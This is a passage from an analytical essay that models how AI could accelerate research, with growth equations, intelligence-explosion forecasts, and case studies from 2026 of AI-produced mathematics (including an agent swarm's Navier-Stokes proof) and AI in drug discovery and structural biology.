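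Nintil points out that Bloom and colleagues don't claim technology has stagnated. They accept that chips and crop yields keep improving, and calculate how much research it takes to sustain that improvement. Böeing and Hünermund later applied the method outside the United States and reached a similar conclusion.

### The growth equation

In 1995 Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, put diminishing returns into an equation that many forecasts of AI progress now use. With the duplication exponent L from earlier, it is

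g = c · N^L / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, N is research effort, A is the current level of technology, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. Growth rises with research effort and falls with the level of technology.

To keep g steady while A doubles, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/L). In the earlier whole-economy example, L/β was about 0.31, so effort has to rise about ninefold with each doubling of technology. For chips, an 18-fold rise over 25 doublings means only 12% more researchers per doubling. Chip density and economy-wide productivity are very different measures, but the comparison shows that returns to research can be high even when effort has risen 18-fold.

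Suppose AI raises research effort tenfold once, after which effort goes back to growing 4% a year. With L = 0.5 and β = 1.6, the equation implies that technology at first grows 3.2 times as fast as it would have without AI. This ratio falls to 2 after about 16 years and eventually to 1, though technology stays about twice as advanced as it would have been. A permanently faster pace requires effort to keep growing faster. For example, doubling the long-run growth rate would require effort to grow 8% a year instead of 4%.

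### When research speeds itself up

Progress in AI research can increase the effort that goes into further AI research. Suppose AI does all of this research on a fixed stock of chips, and A is the efficiency of its software.

1. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so N doubles.
2. Doubling N multiplies the growth rate by 2^L.
3. Ideas are now harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.
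4. Overall, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(L − β).

Progress therefore accelerates if L is greater than β and slows if L is smaller. If L = 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 5.8 years with β = 0.3, ten years with β = 0.5, and 30 years with β = 0.8.

When growth is steady, L/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so past data can help show which case applies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put L/β above 1. Trammell's ceiling on parallel research could still slow or stop the acceleration.

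In most other fields the first step fails. A better battery, for example, does not create more battery researchers. Those fields can benefit from the loop through better AI, or through a richer economy that pays for more research, but their own discoveries don't contribute to it directly. Their researchers also still have to wait for experiments.

AI does not yet do all of AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into three factors: the long-run return to research effort, the extra effort that a more capable model provides, and the gain in capability from better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three exceeds 1. They set the return to effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the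 acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

A one-point improvement is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues, using a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic staff, estimate that speed rose by an average of about 9% per point over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

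This conclusion is fragile. One estimate they list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole training process, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%. The 9% is also an average, and if the whole gain came in the last eight points, each of those added 19%. On the other hand, the fourfold figure is probably too high and covers only labour. With a labour weight of 0.55, it implies that total research effort rose by only about 5% per point.

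### Growth that also pays for research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several sectors. The extended model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one sector make research in others more productive, as when better chips help software researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if neither would alone.

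Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simplified simulation, with values chosen to fit recent AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that simulated output becomes infinite. The simulation assumes this automation, so it does not forecast when companies will achieve it.

Bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI automates tasks fast enough. In the earlier research-task model, the ceiling on the speed-up depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, so if automation keeps spreading, the ceiling can rise before progress reaches it. This works only if AI can eventually take over the tasks that hold research back. Further automation would not help with a wait that nobody can shorten.

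Such waits also rule out a literal singularity, because rounds of improvement can't keep getting shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff in which computing speed first doubles in two years, then in one, then in half a year, and becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling took at least three months, computers would instead be about 8,000 times faster after six years. Because that is still an enormous change, Solomonoff's projection could be roughly right about the years before the predicted singularity even if speed never becomes infinite.

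### Two forecasts for AI research

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects the loop to start soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

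| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in software research uplift per capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported labour speed-up | Mid-2028 |

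These dates agree partly because the methods share data, including METR's estimate and figures from Anthropic. The forecasts also changed abruptly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November, the speedup they now infer from METR's estimate. The group has also erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

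In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI research will set off a self-feeding explosion in the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects rapid progress in the near term, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027.

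They disagree mainly about how far software can improve on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. In the earlier example with L = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the pace of progress rises in proportion to A^0.2. The pace therefore rises only 1.6-fold if software can become ten times as efficient before it reaches a limit, and 16-fold if it can become a million times as efficient. Both cases satisfy the condition for acceleration at the start, but only the second resembles the explosion that Kokotajlo expects.

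Some evidence suggests a low limit. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, software progress with a fixed supply of chips will eventually stall. But companies may have found such algorithms because they were planning larger runs, and might find different ones if the chip supply stopped growing. Kokotajlo also expects accelerating research to remove current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data.

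New data may not settle the dispute. Drawing on a workshop of experts, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, and that the same evidence can fit either view. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration, for example, is consistent with both a temporary speedup and the start of a lasting feedback loop. It would be more informative to test whether software progress keeps accelerating at a company whose computing power has stopped growing.

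## Checking the method on mathematics

Mathematics comes closest to a pure test of the method. Mathematicians run almost no experiments, and proof checkers can easily verify a formal proof, so ideas should be the main constraint.

### What the method predicts

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) divides mathematical research into six stages: discovery (noticing a pattern and proposing a conjecture), problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. Liu's own AI systems target problem solving and verification. If all six stages took equal time and those two became instant, the whole cycle would be only 1.5 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. This limit would not apply to a measure that counts only answered questions.

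The method then makes four predictions:

- AI should answer precise questions that people have already posed many times faster than before.
- Success rates on lists of open problems should be low and uneven, because extra copies cannot help with a problem that the model has no chance of solving.
- Weak judgment about which proof to attempt should cost little, because agents can check most attempts.
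- New theories and human understanding should speed up much less, and unread proofs should pile up.

Anyone who writes these predictions in December 2026 already knows much of the outcome, so a match is weaker evidence than it would be for a forecast made in 2025.

### The Navier-Stokes run

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that they have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", its speed growing without limit in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The official statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

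OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents proved versions C and D of the problem. On September 1, OpenAI researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model, still in training, to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received versions A and B and others received C and D, so the effort did not depend on guessing the answer correctly.

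The researchers also assigned some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier-Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that solutions of these equations can blow up with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and shared them between groups. They switched to a further trained version of the model when it became available. People decided where to concentrate the effort and when to share results, while the model produced the mathematics.

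A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. They had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. The terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. The model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. According to Liu, the Lean version is about 230,000 lines long.

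OpenAI has not published an exact cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put it in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra, with Navier-Stokes accounting for about $6.5 million. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an outside guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was closer to $1 million.

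In his interview with Noam Brown, Patel compared the 130 billion tokens to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. To estimate what parallel search added, it is more useful to compare the team with a single AI agent. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, one agent writing at the same speed would need about 100 years to produce as much text. It would probably need far less text, because it would not repeat other agents' work or read their messages. If the duplication exponent is 0.5, the team was 100 times faster than one agent, which would have needed about a year. Nobody has tried this with a single agent, so the true speedup could be well above or below 100.

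Some of the work in the run was also sequential. If the Euler group started at the same time as the others, the Navier-Stokes agents had the Euler group's proof for only about the last 38 hours. Adding more agents to Navier-Stokes could not have produced that proof sooner.

### How near the result already was

Mathematicians had already done much of the groundwork. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to make fluids blow up with an irregular outside force. Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster at New York University and Levent Alpöge at Anthropic, spent about a year extending this approach to smooth forces with the help of Claude and Codex. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) dates their main results on the Euler and Boussinesq equations to August 15 and the first Lean check to August 22. Buckmaster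 and Alpöge posted the proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement.

Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of his progress with Alpöge. OpenAI confirms that the rumour it acted on turned out to concern Buckmaster and Alpöge, but says its researchers and agents saw none of their work before its release. It also says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. OpenAI recognises their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force and points out that its own Euler result has no such force.

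Whoever deserves the credit, the field was probably close to this result. *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026) lists five closely related blow-up results that appeared at about the same time as its own. Simultaneous discoveries usually mean that enough people are working on a problem, although several of these came from the same two teams, which had heard about each other's progress. Even a mistaken rumour of progress helps other researchers, because it suggests that a problem everyone considers out of reach may be worth trying.

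The agents started from nearly everything mathematicians had learned in the 90 years since Leray's work, so dividing those 90 years by the run's 88 hours, which gives about 9,000, is the wrong way to measure the speed-up. If Buckmaster and Alpöge would have reached the same theorem in another six months, the run brought it forward by six months. On November 20, the two posted a proof that blow-up can happen even without an outside force, which Liu describes as the harder and more interesting question.

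### Other results in 2026

In January, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several of the easier Erdős problems. One turned out to have been a question in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AI models resolved harder problems within months. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The question dates from 1946, and OpenAI (2026) calls it one of the best known in its field. Days later, Anthropic reported that its own model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. This suggests that the two companies' models can reach some of the same ideas, so running both would have produced less than twice as many discoveries as running one. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, leaving open the two-dimensional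 case, which experts care about most.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly the limit can change. Posed in 1859, it says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Claude generated more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens. It failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven share of these zeros on the line from about 42% to more than 66%. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the whole hypothesis. A September estimate that treated the August failure as evidence of a lasting limit would have been wrong within three months.

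### Success rates and missing failures

Announcements of solved problems reveal little about how often AI fails. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described new results on ten problems and put the cost of the tokens needed to solve them at roughly $2,000. Willison reads this as the cost per problem, and noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it spent as much on without solving them. If each attempt costs $2,000 and 1% of attempts succeed, each solution costs an average of $200,000.

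Fixed lists avoid this problem because they count every attempt.

| List and AI system | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, Google DeepMind's Aletheia (February) | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| First Proof, OpenAI's internal model (February) | 10 | about 5 | 50% |
| First Proof, Aletheia (February) | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 groups of results | about 9% |

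The First Proof problems came from mathematicians' current research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says at least a couple had been open for years before their setters solved them. All ten had proofs that experts could find, whereas some Erdős problems may need methods that nobody has. This probably explains most of the difference between 0.6% and 60% for the same system in the same month.

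The October figure is less reliable. About half of the 722 manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI released them, and within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14. OpenAI also chose the problems, and a group of related results is not the same as one solved problem. The rise from 0.6% to 9% therefore reflects both better models and a different list of problems. Running the October model on the same 700 Erdős problems would separate these two effects.

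The Navier-Stokes effort also had failures, since OpenAI started on all the open Millennium problems and reported solving only one. But OpenAI moved agents away from the other problems, so they did not get a full trial.

### The speed-up on different measures

*Theorems proved.* The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* that ten good papers a year is a fantastic career. That is roughly 200 working hours per paper. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the October results averaged about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro's standard, which suggests a speed-up of about 70 times. If failed attempts took equally long and 9% succeeded, each result used about 32 hours, and the speed-up falls to about 6 times. But a company can run all the attempts at once, so results can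 arrive far faster than either estimate implies. Neither estimate accounts for differences in quality.

One measure of the speed-up is how quickly famous problems are closed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts the number of Millennium problems remaining before September at six of seven, which implies that mathematicians had closed one in 26 years. AI then helped to close two more in less than three months. That rate is about 200 times the earlier one, but three events are too few for a precise estimate. At the new pace, the remaining four problems would last six months, so this measure would show only a short burst of progress even if AI kept improving.

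There is no good count of new theories, and little sign yet that AI is speeding up their creation. Liu describes one modest case, in which a team of AI agents called Pharos created a framework that unified two problems.

*Human understanding.* Some AI proofs have helped people quickly. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the unit-distance disproof, and Kontorovich recalled that a week after it appeared, others used its ideas to settle the sum-product problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will take longer to understand because it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. Someone reading 1,000 lines an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would need eight and a half years to finish it. Mathematicians will instead look for the main ideas and a shorter proof.

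### Whether proof is the important part

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that asking good questions and opening new fields matter more than proof. Calculation once took up much of mathematicians' time, and the subject continued after machines took it over. Ord expects the same to happen with proof unless AI also learns to do the rest of mathematicians' work, and he finds very little evidence so far that it can.

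Searching through questions at random would not work. More statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that settled each one in a microsecond would not reach the unit-distance problem before the stars burned out. Ord adds that a theorem contains only one more bit of information than the corresponding yes-or-no question, so finding the question can be half the work or more.

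This last step is doubtful, because information measures length, not effort. The Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, fits in a sentence, yet nobody has proved it in nearly three centuries of work. People can also easily create a new question by changing one condition in an old one. Judging which of these questions deserve attention is the difficult part, and here Ord's point about training is stronger. Nobody has a good test of whether a question is worth asking, so developers have little to train a model on. In an interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who is documenting AI's progress in mathematics, discussed how checking the value of a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

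Ord's strongest evidence is that mathematicians took two thousand years after Euclid to think of the key ideas behind geometry in four or more dimensions and the geometry of curved spaces. These fields needed no advanced preparation, and Ord thinks someone could have explained the ideas to Euclid in an afternoon. If so, new fields are a very clear case of progress delayed by a lack of ideas, but AI has not yet shown that it can supply ideas of this kind.

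Patel largely agrees with Ord about mathematics, but replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Both positions fit the evidence. People posed the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem long before AI solved them, so these results show how much AI can do with existing questions but give little evidence about where new ones will come from. Ord also thinks that proofs within one field soon run into diminishing returns, because mathematicians find most of the deep but approachable theorems in the first few decades. If he is right, proving theorems faster without opening new fields would use up the backlog, and progress would then slow. Ord's view therefore matters much more for an estimate of the next 20 years than for one of the next two, which can lean towards Patel's.

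### Parallel search, better models or cheap checking

Three changes could explain the surge of 2026: more agents working at once, better models, and cheaper checking of proofs.

The October release is the best evidence for better models. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI worked on thousands of problems, but most of its successes did not need a large team of agents. The Riemann zeta result in August used only about 60 agents and roughly 1/4,000 as many tokens as the Navier-Stokes result.

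The same release could show how much parallel search would add. Suppose the model made one attempt at each problem and solved 9% of them. If every problem had a 9% chance of success, 50 attempts at each would solve 99% of them. If 9% of the problems were certain to succeed and the rest were impossible for the model, 49 more attempts at each would solve nothing new. Retrying a random sample of the failed problems would show which case is closer to the truth.

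The main evidence for parallelism is the Navier-Stokes run, in which 10,000 agents worked productively on one hard problem. Nobody has published a comparison with 100 agents given the same model and the Euler proof, and the agents in the run also changed models partway through. It is reasonable to credit the large team with finishing in days, but there is no evidence that a smaller team couldn't have found the proof.

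Liu reports several comparisons that hold the model roughly constant. On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro working alone gave a wrong proof, while a system called Rethlas, running GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. In Rethlas, one agent writes a proof, another checks it for errors without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and the cycle repeats until the checker finds none. Danus, another system, which organises agents like a research group, took about five days to solve a problem that GPT-5.5 Pro could not. These comparisons suggest that results can depend on organisation and checking as well as on the model. But Liu helped to build the systems and chose the examples, and the systems may have used much more computing power than GPT-5.5 Pro.

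Formal checking helped less with finding proofs than one might expect. Rethlas checks its proofs in English, and OpenAI's agents used Lean for Navier-Stokes only after they had a solution. Formal checking helped more with trust, since mathematicians could accept a long proof without first reading every line. It may also have helped the models become better at proofs, because problems with checkable answers are good training material. If so, we should not expect the same improvement in fields without easy checking.

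A better experiment would take several hundred open problems with no published solution and vary the model, the number of agents, and access to a proof checker one at a time, with the same token budget for every run. Comparing 1,000 copies of an older model with one copy of a newer model would be especially informative, because the two explanations, better models and parallelism, predict different winners. Until someone runs this experiment, better models are the best-supported explanation for the number of results, and parallelism for how quickly the hardest one was reached.

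### Where the constraint has moved

In some projects, reviewing proofs already takes longer than producing them. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced work in theoretical subjects that the two researchers expect to need months to review. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told the Quanta panel that he would not check the AI-generated proofs that strangers send him. Another panellist, Akshay Venkatesh, expected immense strain on journals.

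AI can do part of this work. Liu's checking system, OSVerify, uses one agent to flag possible errors and another to confirm them. It found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. In a paper on number theory, it found an error that three leading AI systems had missed in 12 rounds of review. Lean can remove the need to check each step by hand, but as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out, a Lean check of an AI's translation does not guarantee that the ordinary-language proof is correct. Readers who want to learn from a proof need the ordinary-language version.

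Once a proof has been checked, people still have to make sense of it in human terms, which Terence Tao calls digestion. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that Tao thinks the bottleneck in mathematics is shifting from finding arguments to verifying them, explaining them and getting the community to accept them. In his interview with Patel, he expected combinations of people and AI to dominate mathematics for much longer. Making proofs easier to produce could therefore increase the need for mathematicians, at least while people still want to understand the results. The sum-product result supports this, since people found it by reading an AI's proof and reusing its method. But if AI also becomes better at explaining proofs and choosing questions, the need for people could fall again.

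Competition over famous problems may slow the spread of ideas. On September 11, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists signed a declaration that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. Liu describes mathematicians who now keep unfinished ideas secret because other people or AI systems might use them first. The Navier-Stokes dispute gives them a reason to. If many others do the same, a company could report more theorems each year while mathematicians share fewer of the unfinished ideas that later theorems depend on.

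## Checking the method on medicine and materials

Researchers in medicine and materials science have to make each candidate drug or material and test it in the lab, in animals or in people. The method therefore predicts that generating ideas faster will help little on its own. Better ideas could help much more if they reduce the number of tests needed.

### From target to approval

A drug programme starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease, and a molecule that acts on it. After tests in cells and animals, Phase I trials mainly test safety in small groups of people. Phase II trials test for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in large groups. Regulators then review the results.

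The success rates below cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* The trial and review durations are averages for 2011 to 2020 from the trade group BIO. The figure for laboratory and animal tests comes from a 2016 study cited by ASPE, a policy office in the US health department.

| Stage | Average duration | Share that succeed | Programmes per approval |
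|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2.6 years | not given | not given |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% | 15 |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% | 7.1 |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% | 2.0 |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 92% | 1.1 |

Only 6.7% of the programmes that enter Phase I end in approval, so each approval takes about 15 programmes. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* explains that a programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug tested against three cancers counts three times.

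Trials have not become faster. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) reports that clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports that enrolling patients for a single trial took a median of more than 16 months.

### Faster ideas and better ideas

Suppose first that AI produces the same ideas sooner. If a drug takes two years for choosing a target and designing a molecule, then ten for trials and review, cutting the first two years to zero gives a speed-up of 12/10, or 1.2. A longer design stage raises this only slightly. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* cites a company that used AI to find a drug candidate for lung fibrosis in 18 months instead of the usual five or six years. With ten years of trials afterward, the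 total falls from about 15.5 years to 11.5, a speed-up of 1.3.

Now suppose the ideas also get better, so a programme that enters Phase I is twice as likely to end in approval. Each approval then needs 7.5 programmes instead of 15. If companies can start only a fixed number of programmes a year, they get twice as many approvals, even though no trial runs faster.

Amdahl's law misses this second effect because it leaves the number of tests unchanged. The biomedical paper deliberately excludes the replacement of experiments as too hard to predict. Its example is a three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of biological waiting that nobody can speed up. With thinking 100 times faster and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up. If a better hypothesis also halved the number of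 experiments, and the waiting with it, the project would take 1.9 months, a speed-up of about 19 times.

How many trials better ideas save depends on where drugs stop failing.

| Success rates | Phase I programmes per approval | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 15 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Phase I doubles to 94% | 7.5 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Phase II doubles to 56% | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Phase III rises to 100% | 8.3 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

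Better results in Phase I reduce the need only for Phase I trials, which are the smallest. To avoid failed Phase III trials, researchers need to know beforehand which drugs will fail in them.

A more effective drug can also shorten its own trial. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly, so it takes many patients to tell whether they work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. A drug with twice the effect needs a quarter of the patients, and a company that recruits at a steady rate could enrol them in four months instead of 16. But each patient's follow-up would take just as long, and regulators would still want enough patients to reveal rare side effects.

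### AI-designed drugs in trials

The available trial results show an improvement only in Phase I. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares programmes at small biotechnology companies that used AI with those at similar companies that did not. In the latest three-year window, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, a substantially higher rate than the others. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few have finished Phase III to compare.

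If all programmes had a Phase I success rate of 75% instead of 47%, each approval would need 9.4 Phase I programmes instead of 15, but the same number of Phase II and Phase III programmes. Even this gain is uncertain, because the group of AI programmes is small and companies that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. In Norstella's figures, more than 75% of all programmes also passed Phase I in 2006–08, so the rate depends heavily on which drugs companies choose to test and when they give up on them.

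The pattern makes sense given how companies use AI. Roland reports that most of the AI programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. A well-designed molecule may be safer and easier to absorb, which helps in Phase I. But Drug Target Review points out that many drugs that fail late act on their targets as intended, and fail because the theory of the disease was incomplete. To raise success rates in Phase II, companies would have to use AI to choose better targets.

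The lung fibrosis drug, now called rentosertib, is one of the few tests of this, because AI helped find both its target and its molecule. In a Phase IIa trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, so a larger and longer trial could easily produce a different result.

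### AI hypotheses in the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist is a team of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) asked it to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists picked five of its 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. At least one, binimetinib, was hardly a new idea, since it had already shown limited benefit in a Phase II leukaemia trial.

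For a harder test, they asked for candidates without any earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved cell viability at 10 nanomolar in the most sensitive leukaemia cell line, compared with 180 nanomolar in the non-leukaemia control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so as the concentration rose, KIRA6 would harm the control cells before it harmed those two lines.

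Co-Scientist also suggested three kinds of target for liver fibrosis, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. In a third project, it took two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked answer matched a result that a research group had reached but not yet published. The system can supply a good idea quickly, but the group still needed experiments to establish that the idea was right.

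*Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) describes a similar system of the same name from FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory. Robin proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping cells in the retina clear away debris. It suggested drugs, people tested them, and Robin analysed the results and suggested more. Its final choice was ripasudil, which doctors already use for another eye disease. The drug has been tested for macular degeneration only in cells, not yet in patients.

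A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay points out that the laboratory changed the experiment Robin had proposed, using a standard cell line instead of cells taken directly from tissue, and beads instead of natural debris, because these were quicker to get. The commenter also suggests testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones, since a success rate of one in three or three in five is weak evidence by itself about an AI system's judgment.

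Early users of Kosmos, FutureHouse's later system, estimated that it does six months of research in a day. Mitchener and colleagues (2025), who introduced Kosmos, had experts check statements from its reports. The experts found 79% of the statements accurate, but only 58% of those that interpreted or combined findings. Kosmos analyses existing data, so even a perfectly accurate version would speed up only the analysis part of a project.

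*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests asking which level of claim each test supports. The leukaemia and eye results support the claim that a drug affects certain cells in a dish. Most drugs that enter Phase I have already passed such tests, and 93% of the programmes that reach Phase I eventually fail.

Protein design gives a clearer measure of how many experiments good ideas can replace. Pacesa and colleagues (2025) tested proteins that the program BindCraft had designed to bind to chosen targets, and reported success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, a laboratory needs to test 22 designs if each has a 10% chance of binding, or about 230 if each has a 1% chance. A protein that binds to its target still may not change the course of a disease.

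### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold2 is the best historical test of what happens when AI replaces an experiment. Working out a protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted structures, and later expanded the collection to more than 200 million.

Laboratories kept doing the experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, counted 61,638 experimental structures submitted to the public archive from 2017 to early 2024, and found almost no change in the submission rate after AlphaFold's release. One reason is that AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while researchers often want to know its shape when a drug is attached. It also misplaces about 10% of the amino acids whose positions it predicts with very high confidence.

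The predictions did make some experiments easier. X-ray crystallographers can interpret their data more quickly if they start from a similar structure, which a prediction can provide. Among proteins with no known relative in the archive, the share solved this way rose 21 percentage points from just under 50%.

Two other studies report large increases in experimental work. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, find that researchers who build on AlphaFold submit 45% to 49% more structures. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, find 41% more submissions for proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently along their whole length. Total submissions could still be flat, because both studies compare one group with another. Productive researchers were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and laboratories may have moved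 effort from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. An estimate of the speed-up for structural biology as a whole should use the total.

Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold pushed research towards unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans find that the gains came from follow-up work on proteins already in the archive, and that structures from new protein families became less common. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) finds that the share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points above the old trend.

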